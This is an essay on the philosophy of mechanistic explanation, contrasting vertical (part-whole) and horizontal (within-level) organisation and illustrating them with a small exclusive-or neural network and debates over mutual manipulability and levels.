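# Horizontal and vertical organisation in mechanistic explanations of neural networks

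## Mechanisms, neural networks and the two directions of explanation

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how the parts fit together. Physiologists, for example, explain how the heart pumps by describing its chambers, its valves and the order in which the muscle contracts. The vertical side of such an explanation divides a whole into parts, and often divides those parts into smaller ones at lower levels. The horizontal side describes which parts at a single level act on which others, in what order, and how their effects combine.

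Philosophers of science developed the modern theory of mechanistic explanation mainly for biology and neuroscience. Its application to artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image recognisers and chatbots, is newer. A training procedure produces the inner workings of such a network, and researchers then have to find out how the finished network does what it does. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that the philosophers' account suits this work (XAI is short for explainable AI). One reason given is that biology inspired neural networks, so a form of explanation that succeeded in biology should succeed here as well. This reason is weak, since a system inspired by biology need not work like a biological one. A stronger reason is that a network consists of elements that causally affect its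 output and that investigators can, at least in principle, identify.

### Phenomenon, mechanism, component, organisation

A phenomenon is the behaviour or capacity of a whole system that an explanation is meant to account for. One example is the release of neurotransmitter, the chemical by which one nerve cell signals to the next. Kuokkanen (2022) borrows this case from the philosopher Carl Craver in *Vertical-horizontal distinction in resolving the abstraction, hierarchy, and generality problems*. An electrical pulse reaches the end of the nerve fibre and opens calcium channels in the membrane. The calcium concentration inside rises, and more calcium binds to an enzyme, which modifies a protein called synapsin. This frees a vesicle, a small sac full of transmitter, from the cell's internal skeleton. Other proteins direct the vesicle to a release site, where proteins on the vesicle lock onto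 partner proteins on the cell membrane and bring the two membranes together. A local inflow of calcium then causes the locked proteins to open a pore into the gap between the cells.

Together, these parts and their activities, organised so that they produce the phenomenon, are the mechanism. Definitions differ in emphasis. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, whose wording Kuokkanen adopts, describe a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver, as Rabiza reports, describe it in terms of entities and activities. Entities have properties such as location, structure and orientation, while activities bring about change and have a rate and a duration. On this account, a mechanism also has start and end conditions, which here are the arrival of the pulse and the opening of the pore.

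A component is a part whose activity contributes to the phenomenon, so not every piece of a system is a component. If someone cut the end of the nerve fibre into a thousand equal cubes, the cubes would add up to the whole, but the cuts would run through channels and vesicles, and listing the cubes would not explain how the cell releases transmitter. Which parts are components therefore depends on the phenomenon. The calcium channels are components in the release of transmitter, but in explaining the cell's weight they are just some of its mass.

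The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mechanistic explanation illustrates the role of organisation by contrasting a sandpile with a mantle clock. The pile's mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, so rearranging them doesn't change it. Swapping two of the clock's wheels stops it, because the clock depends on where its parts sit and when they move. The entry divides this dependence into spatial relations (size, shape, position, fit), temporal relations (order, rate, duration) and causal relations, such as feedback.

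### Looking back and looking within

The same entry distinguishes two kinds of mechanistic explanation. Philosophers call an explanation etiological when it describes the causes that produced a capacity. An etiological explanation of how children become able to recall episodes from their own lives might cite causes such as the maturing of certain brain regions and the way parents talk with their children. A constitutive explanation describes the working parts of a system that already has the capacity, such as those with which human beings encode these memories. Both kinds describe causes arranged in space and time.

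Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, makes much the same distinction with the terms "horizontal" and "vertical". A horizontal explanation accounts for a particular event by citing earlier events, such as explaining that a window broke because somebody threw a stone at it. A vertical explanation accounts for a feature or disposition of a thing by citing its components, such as explaining the way glass shatters by its molecular structure. Drayson intends these terms to be more neutral than "etiological" and "constitutive", because they classify explanatory accounts and leave open whether an account is true and how the two kinds relate.

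In a constitutive explanation, the relation between the organised components and the activity of the whole is called constitution. It is not a causal relation, and philosophers dispute how best to define it. The opening of the calcium channels happens first and causes the vesicle to come free, but it is a stage in the release of transmitter, not an earlier event that sets off the whole process.

For a trained neural network, the two questions are clearly distinct. The backward-looking question is how the network acquired its abilities, and the answer refers to the training data, the training procedure and the network's initial state. The inward-looking question is how the trained network turns an input into an output. Two networks with different histories could in principle have identical inner workings, and the second question would then have the same answer for both.

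### What a neural network consists of

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, sometimes called a neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A positive incoming number raises the sum if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. In the oldest design, the unit outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. Most modern networks use smoother functions. A common one outputs 0 for any negative sum and the sum itself otherwise, and a constant that the unit adds to the sum beforehand serves the same purpose as the threshold.

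A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input. Training sets the network's weights by adjusting them in many small steps to reduce its errors. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input.

The units of a neural network are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, and each later layer computes its values from the layer before it, ending with the output layer. The layers in between are called hidden. Each layer is a processing stage in a causal sequence. A "higher" layer is one that comes later in this sequence, and its units do not contain the units of earlier layers as parts.

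Current language models are transformers, a more elaborate kind of neural network. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token position a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The model keeps a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to the stream, so later layers receive the original vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

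Each layer computes with attention heads and an ordinary small network of units. The attention heads, several of which work in parallel, carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head calculates how much weight to give to the available positions (in most language models, only that position and those before it), mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at that position. The small network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into a score for each possible next token.

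### A network that computes exclusive-or

A much smaller network, one that computes exclusive-or, can illustrate both directions of explanation. Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. A staircase light with a switch on each floor follows the same rule, because flipping either switch changes the light.

No single threshold unit can compute XOR. Suppose one could, with weights w1 and w2 and a threshold t, so that it comes on exactly when w1·x1 + w2·x2 > t. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so t is not negative. It has to come on when either input alone is 1, so w1 > t and w2 > t. Adding these gives w1 + w2 > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t is not negative. So the unit also comes on when both inputs are 1, where XOR requires it to stay off.

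Three units suffice. Call the two hidden units h1 and h2 and the output unit y, and let them follow these rules:

- h1 = 1 if x1 + x2 > 0.5, otherwise 0
- h2 = 1 if x1 + x2 > 1.5, otherwise 0
- y = 1 if h1 − h2 > 0.5, otherwise 0

Every weight is +1 except the weight from h2 to y, which is −1. There are only four possible inputs, so one can check them all.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | y |
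|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for x1, x2 and y describe the phenomenon, that the network computes exclusive-or, but do not explain it. An explanation has to use the columns in between. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the corresponding point about gases. The ideal gas law describes how a gas behaves when heated, and for that reason it cannot explain why the gas behaves that way.

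The vertical description divides the network into components and specifies what each one does. The unit h1 comes on when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The unit h2 comes on only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. The unit y combines the two, coming on when h1 is on and h2 is off. Together, the three units compute exclusive-or, because y comes on when at least one input is 1 but not both. All three are one mechanistic level below the network, where a mechanistic level is a place in a hierarchy of parts and wholes. The units h1 and h2 are in the hidden layer and y is in the output layer, but they are still at the same mechanistic level, because y comes after h1 and h2 and does not have them as parts.

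The horizontal description concerns the connections among the three units. Both inputs go to both hidden units, which work in parallel without affecting each other. Their outputs go to y with opposite signs. When only one input is 1, only h1 is on, and its signal turns y on. When both are 1, the signal from h2 cancels the signal from h1, and y stays off. A parts list such as "an OR unit, an AND unit and a combining unit" does not specify these connections.

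Somebody chose these weights and thresholds by hand, and each unit has a job with a familiar name. Units in trained networks rarely have such clear jobs. Rabiza observes that studying a single unit of a large network in isolation usually doesn't reveal what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole. Researchers therefore look for larger or more scattered candidates, such as groups of connected units or patterns of activation across many units.

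### Several meanings of "horizontal" and "vertical"

Philosophers have used the two words for at least five distinctions.

- Antecedent cause against underlying ground: this is Drayson's use, and she refers to an earlier discussion by José Luis Bermúdez.
- Dynamical against mechanistic explanation: for Lyre (2017), in *Structures, dynamics and mechanisms in neuroscience*, a dynamical law works horizontally, across many different systems, and a mechanistic explanation goes vertically into the causal detail of one.
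- Principles of organisation: Baxendale (2018), in *Levels of Organisation in Scientific Practice*, counts as vertical whatever places things at different levels, and as horizontal the divisions and interactions within a level and the drawing of a system's boundary.
- Abstraction: in Kuokkanen's terms, a vertical abstraction leaves out whole levels and a horizontal one leaves out details within a level.
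- Explanatory modes: Kostić, who writes on explanations from patterns of connection, distinguishes a horizontal from a vertical mode by the perspective from which someone asks the question.

From here on, "vertical" and "horizontal" have the same basic meaning as in the exclusive-or example. Vertical organisation is the relation between a whole and its components, repeated down through the levels, and horizontal organisation is the connection, order and interaction of components at one level. Baxendale's use is the closest to this one but is broader, because his vertical principles include ordering by size and relations of control as well as division into parts. He also treats the principles as tools scientists use to represent a system for some purpose, and does not claim that nature is already divided along these lines.

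The uses can conflict over a single case. A pendulum and an electrical circuit may obey the same equation of oscillation. Lyre calls that equation horizontal because it covers both systems, and he places the arrangement of the pendulum's rod and bob in the vertical, mechanistic direction. In the basic use, that arrangement is horizontal organisation. Drayson's use only partly overlaps with the basic one. For example, we can explain why y stayed at 0 on a particular occasion by saying that both inputs were 1, so h1 and h2 both came on and their signals cancelled. This explanation is horizontal in her sense because it traces an event to earlier events, and it follows the network's horizontal organisation from left to right. But the same connections also help explain how the network can compute exclusive-or at all, and Drayson would call that explanation vertical.

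The terms "horizontal" and "vertical" come from how people draw. Drayson quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who says that people usually draw causes along a horizontal line, with the past on the left, and put the large above the small. Diagrams of transformers follow a different convention, mostly showing layers rising from bottom to top and token positions running from left to right. These directions don't match the basic use of the terms, although they make an attention head seem to work horizontally, because it carries information between positions, and make the passage from one layer to the next seem vertical. Suppose a head in the fifth layer passes a result to a head in the twentieth, and both contribute to some task. The two heads are components of one mechanism and neither is part of the other, so the link between them is horizontal organisation, although the diagram draws it upwards.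 The vertical relation holds between each head and the mechanism it belongs to, and no arrow in the diagram represents it.

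## Vertical organisation: parts, wholes and levels

The relation between a component and its mechanism also determines what counts as a level. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) place one thing, X, at a lower level than another, S, exactly when S does something whose mechanism has X among its components. Philosophers usually call the whole's activity S's ψ-ing and the part's activity X's φ-ing, where the Greek letters psi and phi stand for any verb. When X is a component in the mechanism for S's ψ-ing, X's φ-ing is one level below it. If X is itself a mechanism, its components are a level further down.

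Their example is the eye, which turns light into a pattern of activity in the optic nerve. One level down, a lens inverts and focuses the light, and the retina converts it into neural activity. The retina's components include rods and cones, cells that change their electrical state with the light. A rod has its own mechanism, in which light activates a molecule called rhodopsin, which sets off a chain of reactions that lowers the concentration of another molecule, cyclic GMP. The drop closes sodium channels in the cell's membrane. The sodium channels are therefore three levels below the eye.

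Craver and Bechtel say that investigators stop dividing a mechanism into smaller parts when they reach parts they regard as unproblematic or lack the tools to go further, and that most explanations cover only a few levels. Bechtel (2022), in *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing*, later proposed a stopping point that depends less on the investigator. He says an explanation should go down to the level where the parts perform the activities that account for the phenomenon. For information processing in the brain, he puts this at the chemistry of transmitters and receptors, because neurons respond to chemical signals in many different ways that a wiring diagram doesn't show. By the same standard, an explanation of the exclusive-or network could stop at its units, because every unit multiplies, adds and compares in the same way, and only the weights and thresholds differ.

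### What the definition ranks

On this definition, a level is always a level of some particular mechanism, so cells do not form a single level across all of nature with molecules on another level beneath them. Mechanistic levels also do not correspond to the sciences, as levels do in the account that Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam published in 1958. Other kinds of level, such as the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, are different ways of describing one system and are not related as part and whole.

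Size does not define mechanistic levels either. A component cannot be bigger than the mechanism that contains it, but one thing is not at a lower level than another just because it is smaller. A virus that infects an elephant is not one of the elephant's components, so the two are not at different mechanistic levels. The components of one mechanism can also differ enormously in size, and Bechtel places them at the same level as long as they interact to produce the phenomenon.

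The definition ranks two things only when one is a component of the other, directly or through intermediate steps. For example, the addition inside h2 is one level below h2 and two levels below the network. But the definition does not rank the addition inside h1 against the unit h2, since neither is part of the other. The addition inside h1 is two steps below the network and h2 is one step below it, but these counts measure only distance from the network and do not place the addition below h2.

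### Why causes do not run between levels

People often say that a whole acts on its parts, as when playing tennis makes a player's muscle cells use more glucose, or that a part acts on the whole, as when a heart attack kills a general. Craver and Bechtel argue that such claims can be true even though no cause crosses from one level to another in these cases.

One reason is that a cause and its effect have to be distinct, whereas a whole and its parts overlap. They quote the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that speaking a whole sentence does not cause a person to speak its first half. Theories on which a cause transfers something to its effect support the same conclusion. If a component has an electric charge, the mechanism has that charge too because it contains the component, so no transfer is needed.

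Timing is a further problem. Suppose a component's state gives the whole some property at the same moment that the whole's having that property gives the component its state. Each would have to be in place before the other, a circle that Jaegwon Kim described. Letting the influence take time in both directions could break the circle. But causation usually runs one way. A virus causes spots on the skin, for example, but the spots don't cause the infection. Dependence between a mechanism and its components goes both ways, because a change in the mechanism is also a change in at least some of its components.

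Craver and Bechtel concede that none of these arguments is decisive, since someone could adopt a looser notion of cause. Their case depends more on their alternative to top-down causation, which they call a mechanistically mediated effect. It combines ordinary causes, which stay within a level, with constitution, which relates one level to another. When the tennis player serves, nerve signals make the muscles use up ATP, the molecule that powers contraction. This leaves more of the by-product ADP, which allows the cells to break down more glucose. Every step is a causal relation between components. The nerve and muscle activity that starts the chain also partly constitutes playing tennis, so it is true that the cells used more glucose because the player started playing.

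The heart attack example runs in the opposite direction, from part to whole. When the heart stops, the other tissues get no oxygen and cease to function. At some point this loss of function is the general's death, so Craver and Bechtel do not count the death as a further effect.

The same translation works for the exclusive-or network. When both inputs are 1, they turn h2 on, and h2 then keeps y off. Someone may say that h2 came on because the network was computing the exclusive-or of 1 and 1, but h2 coming on is a stage in that computation. The computation does not act on h2 in addition to the inputs.

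This assumes that a mechanism explains whatever the whole does. People who believe in strongly emergent properties, which no arrangement of parts can explain, will reject that assumption. Craver and Bechtel answer that such properties would not be at a higher mechanistic level, so their relation to the parts is a different problem.

### Telling a component from an idle piece

To use the definition, one has to know which parts are components. Craver's test for this is called mutual manipulability. As Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it, three conditions are together enough to establish that X's φ-ing is a component in the mechanism for S's ψ-ing:

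- X is part of S.
- Under the conditions that the explanation concerns, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
- Under the same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

The test follows laboratory practice, which Craver and colleagues illustrate with the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm backs away when something touches its head. In a bottom-up experiment, a researcher removes or stimulates a part, such as the touch-sensitive neuron ALML, and watches what the worm does. In a top-down experiment, the researcher taps the worm's head and records whether ALML fires.

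In the exclusive-or network, h2 passes the test in both directions. On the input (1,1), both hidden units are on and y is off. Fixing h2 at 0 raises h1 − h2 to 1, above y's threshold of 0.5, so the output changes from 0 to 1 and the network no longer computes exclusive-or. In the top-down direction, changing the input from (0,1) to (1,1) changes h2 from 0 to 1.

Suppose someone adds two useless units to the network. The unit h3 follows the same rule as h2, but its weight to y is 0, so it has no effect. The unit h4 comes on only if x1 + x2 is greater than 2.5, which never happens, and its weight to y is −1. The table compares them with h2 and with the weight from h2 to y.

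| Part | Does changing the input change it? | Does changing it change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| h2 | Yes: going from (0,1) to (1,1) turns it on | Yes: fixing it at 0 on (1,1) turns y on |
| h3 | Yes: going from (0,1) to (1,1) turns it on | No |
| h4 | No: it is always off | Yes: forcing it on for (0,1) turns y off |
| Weight from h2 to y | No: it is always −1 | Yes: setting it to 0 on (1,1) turns y on |

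The answer to both questions is yes only for h2. Craver calls something like h3 a sterile effect, because it responds to what the mechanism does but contributes nothing to it. His example is the extra blood flow that brain scanners detect when people perform a task. He says preventing the increase would not stop them from performing the task.

But h4 and the weight get the same answers, although the network works just as well without h4 and fails without the weight. Craver's rule for calling a part irrelevant doesn't settle the status of h3, h4 or the weight, because it requires manipulation to fail in both directions. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that Craver nonetheless excludes blood flow because of a single failure. They infer that he needs mutual manipulability to be necessary as well as sufficient. Craver and colleagues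 insist that he only ever offered it as sufficient.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a more basic objection. Craver took his notion of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention on one variable may affect a second variable only through the first. Otherwise the second might have changed for some other reason.

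But a whole cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes, so any intervention that changes the whole also changes some part, and not by way of the whole. In the exclusive-or network, switching the input from (0,1) to (1,1) was supposed to change the network's computation and thereby affect h2. But h2's turning on is part of the change in the computation, so nobody can change the computation while holding everything else fixed to see whether h2 follows. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it reaches two variables by separate routes, and on this argument every intervention on a whole is fat-handed.

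Mechanists have responded in several ways. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, accepts fat-handed interventions and uses them to explain how levels are related without causation between them. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, proposes representing the phenomenon with several variables, one for each temporal phase. A phase that ends before a component acts does not overlap with the component's activity, so an ordinary causal test becomes possible.

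Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, also accept fat-handed interventions but restrict them. If an intervention has to change the whole and a part together, one can still require it to hit only one thing at each lower level. They call an intervention on a part horizontally surgical if it meets three requirements:

- It causes a change in the part.
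- If it changes both the part and the whole, these changes happen at the same time.
- It directly changes at most one thing on every level below the whole.

If such an intervention changes both the part and the whole, they argue, the part is a component.

They illustrate this with an amplifier that has two transistors in a row. The first has a working heat sink, and the second's heat sink has come loose. Switching on the voltage amplifies the signal and warms the working heat sink. But the heat sink warms only after the transistor has acted, so it fails the simultaneity requirement. A hammer blow that smashed both the loose heat sink and the first transistor would change the amplification at once. But it wouldn't show that the loose heat sink is a component, because the blow hits two things on the same level.

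To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose a horizontally surgical intervention changes both a part and the whole, but the part is not a component. A whole cannot change without a simultaneous change in at least one component on each lower level, so some component on the part's level must have changed simultaneously. Simultaneous changes cannot cause each other, so the intervention must have changed the part and the component directly. It therefore directly changed two things on one level, which a horizontally surgical intervention cannot do.

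In the enlarged exclusive-or network, fixing h2 directly is horizontally surgical, but switching the input from (0,1) to (1,1) is not, because it turns on both h2 and h3. The requirement of simultaneity is harder to check, because an investigator observes y, which responds only after h2 has changed. To say that the computation changed at the same moment as h2, the investigator must already count h2's state as part of the computation, which is what the test was supposed to establish. Baumgartner and colleagues do not settle whether their condition is also necessary. Some components may not allow the required intervention, just as nobody can move the moon to test its effect on the tides.

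### Components as what lies between input and output

Craver and colleagues answer the objection by dropping interventions on wholes. They describe a phenomenon as a process that begins with an input and ends with an output, such as a tap on the worm's head and the worm's backward movement. A researcher who sets the whole to work is really just supplying the input. The components are whatever lies causally between the input and the output, and Craver and colleagues call this relation causal betweenness. Three experimental results count as evidence that a part has it:

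- When researchers supply the input but block the part, the output changes or fails to occur.
- When they stimulate the part, the output occurs.
- When they supply the input and the output follows, they also find the part active.

Each of these is an ordinary causal experiment, so Woodward's requirements no longer cause a problem. Craver and colleagues add a condition they call matching, that the part must do the same sort of thing, within an overlapping range of values, in all the experiments. Suppose a neuron fires in oscillating bursts when a hair touches the worm's head, and the worm turns when researchers drive the same neuron with a steady train of 80 pulses a second. Both could count as "activating" the neuron, but the second experiment does not show that the bursts make the worm turn. The strength of an activity also matters, because extreme stimulation can kill a neuron, while brushing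 with a hair cannot, however much is applied.

The unit h2 passes all of these tests. Blocking it on (1,1) turns y on. Forcing it on for (0,1) turns y off, which is the output that (1,1) normally gives. On (1,1), h2 is on. The values match, because h2 only takes the values 0 and 1. Blocking h3 or h4 doesn't change the output on any input, so both fail. Mutual manipulability couldn't separate h4 from the weight, but the blocking test does, because removing the weight changes the output on (1,1).

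Craver and colleagues do not require every component to pass tests of removal and stimulation. Each kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself, so removing one has no visible effect, although both are components. (Backup components in language models can hide the effect of an ablation in the same way.) Their other exception is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the axle between the pedals. Stimulating the bracket cannot make a bicycle move, but Craver and colleagues still count it as a component of the mechanism that turns pedalling into motion.

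### Has the vertical relation become horizontal?

Baumgartner and Casini think it has. Mutual manipulability was supposed to capture a two-way dependence between whole and part that differs from causation. On the new account, the part depends on the input and the output depends on the part, and both are causal relations among separate things at one level. Constitutive explanation would then be just a kind of causal explanation. Harinen (2014) developed an earlier version of the idea in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* and accepted a similar result, calling it a surprising consequence that many of the relations between levels in a mechanism turn out to be causal.

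Baumgartner and Casini also argue that supplying an input does not change the phenomenon. The network still computes exclusive-or when its input changes from (0,1) to (1,1). To change what it computes, someone would have to alter the network itself, for instance by raising y's threshold to 1.5 so that y never comes on. Likewise, tapping a worm's head does not change how the worm responds to taps, but rewiring its nervous system might.

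Craver and colleagues reply that the levels remain, because the process from input to output is a whole, the activities of the components are its parts, and no cause runs between the process and those parts. This seems right. Saying that h2 lies on the path from the inputs to y describes horizontal organisation, while saying that the computation has h2's activity as a part describes vertical organisation. But anyone who knows the first fact can infer the second without further experiment, so Baumgartner and Casini are right that the experiments no longer detect a special, non-causal kind of dependence.

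Betweenness alone does not sort things into levels, though. The pair of units h1 and h2 lies between the inputs and y, as do h2 alone and the adding inside h2. They are on different levels because the adding is part of h2 and h2 is part of the pair. The causal tests do not establish these part-whole relations.

Baumgartner and Casini also complain that "between" is unclear. It might mean only that the part is on a causal path from the input to the output, in which case one experiment is redundant and matching has no purpose. Or it might mean that some influence actually passes from the input through the part to the output. A part can be on a causal path even if no influence passes through it. Suppose a drug lowers testosterone, and testosterone below some threshold makes hair grow. If the drug never lowers testosterone that far, there is a causal path from the drug to hair growth, but the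 drug has no influence on hair growth.

If a part must transmit influence from input to output, passing the tests is not enough. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system with two routes from input to output. The part on one route responds to the input only under one background condition and affects the output only under others. It can pass every test if each experiment is run under a suitable background condition, even though it never transmits the input's influence to the output. Experimenters can check for this by keeping the background fixed, blocking the other route and seeing whether the input still affects the output. Experiments on neural networks with parallel routes should include the same check.

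The bicycle bracket causes a different problem because pedalling does not change it, so it isn't causally between the pedalling and the motion. One could widen the account to include standing conditions, but then gravity and moderate temperatures would also count as components of almost every mechanism. The obvious way to exclude gravity is to say that the bracket is part of the bicycle and gravity is not. But this reintroduces the whole, S, with its boundary, which Craver and colleagues had set aside.

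In neural networks, cases like the bracket are the norm. No input changes a trained network's weights, so strictly speaking the weights are not causally between the input and the output, although the network could not do anything without them. One can count them as components because they are parts of the network and changing them changes what it does. But then parthood helps to decide what is a component, so constitution must involve more than causal betweenness.

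A kidney can fail the tests and still be a component, so we can never use the account to conclude that h3 is idle. Baumgartner and Casini object that such an account gives no grounds for criticising an explanation that includes irrelevant parts. They prefer a rival theory, No De-Coupling, which they claim keeps constitution non-causal and separates components from everything else.

### Hierarchies that depend on the chosen function

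Which parts count as components can depend on which phenomenon we choose to explain. If an engineer used the exclusive-or network only to detect that both inputs are on, by reading off h2, then h1 and y would play no part. Craver holds that the function we assign to a mechanism reflects our perspective and is not an objective feature of the mechanism. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, a preprint, argues against him that the levels must then reflect our perspective too, since the function determines what the parts are. For example, the ancient physician Galen believed that the heart shunts clean blood past blood that carries waste, so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey believed that the heart is a pump, so he picked out its muscles.

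A mechanist can accept that we choose which phenomenon to explain without accepting that we choose everything else. The wall of the heart doesn't filter blood, whatever anyone thinks the heart is for. Similarly, the engineer can choose to explain how the network computes exclusive-or, but can't choose whether h3 contributes to that computation.

Dewhurst and Isaac (2023), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, argue that even a fixed phenomenon may not have a single correct hierarchy. Their example is the firing of one neuron as part of a computation in the brain. The usual explanation is that another neuron releases transmitter at a synapse, which puts the sending and receiving neurons at the same level. But groups of neurons also generate an electromagnetic field that can affect when a neuron fires, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Dewhurst and Isaac treat the field as a whole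 made up of the group's activity. Since the field acts on the receiving neuron, they put the two on one level and the neurons of the group on the level below. If the sending neuron belongs to the group, it is at the same level as the receiving neuron in one hierarchy and below it in the other.

The example only works if ephaptic coupling has a role in normal brain function, which neuroscientists still dispute. Dewhurst and Isaac cite a 2019 experiment on tissue from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The experimenters cut the tissue so that no signal could cross through synapses, but slow waves of activity still spread. A computer model showed how ephaptic coupling could explain this. The experiment is good evidence that fields can carry activity from neuron to neuron, but much weaker evidence that they help an intact brain compute.

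Bechtel's general answer to such cases is that levels are relative to the mechanism under study, so items at the same level in one mechanism may be at different levels in another. Dewhurst and Isaac test this answer on a surgeon who talks with a patient while operating on the patient's brain. Their brains seem to be at the same level in the conversation and at different levels in the operation, but there is no conflict because the conversation and the operation are different mechanisms. Dewhurst and Isaac accept this answer for surgery, but argue that it doesn't carry over to the synapse and the field, because both contribute to a single phenomenon, the firing of a particular neuron.

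Their argument also needs the premise that things which act on each other must be at the same level. Craver and Bechtel say that causes stay within a level, but under their definition of levels, this only rules out causation between a whole and its own components. If the sending neuron is a component of the field, it is at a lower level than the field, but the definition doesn't rank the receiving neuron relative to either of them. Dewhurst and Isaac recognise that some of Craver's remarks fit this reading, on which composition alone defines levels, but they object that it no longer distinguishes a mechanism from any other collection of causes and parts. Craver can reply that a mechanism's components must contribute to a phenomenon, a requirement that an arbitrary collection would not meet. It is also doubtful that neurons are parts of the field. Electrical currents in neurons produce the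 field, so it looks more like an effect of the neurons, in which case there is only one hierarchy.

### Doing without levels

Some philosophers would rather give up levels altogether. According to Dewhurst and Isaac, Markus Eronen objects that levels as local as Craver's do not match how biologists use the word. He proposes speaking of composition and scale instead. Mechanists can agree with much of this. Craver and colleagues themselves remark that the image of above and below can make the relation sound more mysterious than it is. If "h2 is one level below the network" means only that h2 is a component in the network's mechanism, little is lost by dropping the word "level". But composition and scale cannot fully replace levels, because they do not distinguish h2 from the idle unit h3, which is also part of the network and is the same size.

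John Bickle and two co-authors go further in *New research tools suggest a "levels-less" image of the behaving organism*, and they also announce the end of the dispute over reduction in the title. Bickle had earlier defended what he calls ruthless reduction, the view that neuroscientists should intervene on the smallest parts they can reach, currently molecules, and measure the effect on behaviour. On this view, if the behaviour changes, the molecules explain it.

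Such experiments do not require causes between levels, and Craver and Bechtel would describe them as tracing ordinary causes from the molecule through the rest of the mechanism. They disagree with Bickle about whether the result is already an explanation. Bechtel answers that the same components can produce different phenomena when they are arranged differently or placed in different surroundings. Fixing h2 at 0 and watching y turn on is an experiment of the kind Bickle favours. It shows that h2 matters, but not that h2 works by cancelling the signal from h1, which depends on how the two units connect to y.

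## Horizontal organisation: how the arrangement of parts matters

Suppose someone swaps the outgoing weights of h1 and h2 in the exclusive-or network, so that h1 has a weight of −1 to y and h2 has a weight of +1. The network still has an OR unit, an AND unit and a combining unit, and its six weights have the same values as before. But y now comes on only if h2 − h1 is greater than 0.5. Since h2 is never on without h1, that difference is always 0 or −1, so the output is always 0. Both arrangements have the same parts, so a list of the parts cannot explain why only one of them computes exclusive-or.

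### When arrangement makes no difference

Some properties of a whole do not depend on how its parts are arranged. The network's six weights, for instance, add up to 4 in both arrangements. In an essay of 2006, the philosopher William Wimsatt gives four conditions for a property of a whole to be a mere aggregate of the properties of its parts:

- Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for others of the relevant kind, leaves the property as it was.
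- Adding or removing parts changes the property only in amount.
- Taking the system apart and regrouping the pieces leaves the property as it was.
- The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property.

Computing exclusive-or fails the first condition. The units h1 and h2 receive the same inputs with the same weights, so exchanging their outgoing weights is equivalent to swapping the units, and the network then no longer computes exclusive-or. Exclusive-or also fails the second condition, because a network without h2 computes OR, which is a different function rather than a smaller amount of exclusive-or. It fails the fourth because h2 works by cancelling the effect of h1.

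Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it fails at least one condition. This is much weaker than strong emergence, which no arrangement of parts can explain. His example is an electronic oscillator, made by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed circuit with a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates alone, but engineers can use a standard theory to derive the frequency of the oscillation from the parts' properties and the way they are connected. Mechanistic explanations normally explain properties that are emergent in this sense.

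The role of arrangement is easy to overlook. If several ideal amplifiers stand in series, each multiplying the signal from the one before, their order makes no difference. Amplifiers with strengths of 2, 3 and 5 multiply a signal by 30 in any order. Wimsatt points out that total amplification looks like an aggregate property here only because we take the series for granted. If two of the amplifiers instead receive the signal side by side and the third amplifies the sum of their outputs, the total depends on which two are side by side. With 2 and 3 side by side, it is (2 + 3) × 5 = 25. With 2 and 5 side by side, it is (2 + 5) × 3 = 21. Real amplifiers also distort very weak and very strong signals, so their order can matter even in series.

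Whether a property is an aggregate can also depend on how one divides the system. An egg or sperm cell receives one chromosome from each pair, and which one it receives from one pair is usually independent of which it receives from another. A geneticist can therefore estimate how often a combination of chromosomes occurs by multiplying their frequencies. Multiplying the frequencies of individual genes would generally give the wrong answer, because genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. Wimsatt observes that scientists tend to regard a division as natural when it comes close to meeting the four conditions, since it gives them simpler regularities. He warns that they then forget the special circumstances in which those regularities hold.

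### Place, time and cause

The difference between the two exclusive-or arrangements is causal, since it concerns which unit has which effect on y. Spatial organisation matters little here, because a computer can store the units' values anywhere in its memory. It matters more in a clock, which stops if a wheel is moved.

Temporal organisation matters, although the description of the network has so far ignored it. Suppose the signal from h2 takes one step longer to reach y than the signal from h1. When both inputs change from 0 to 1, y at first receives only the signal from h1 and comes on. One step later, the signal from h2 arrives and turns y off. The network briefly gives the wrong answer, although its units and weights are unchanged. When both inputs return to 0, the signal from h1 stops first, so y stays off.

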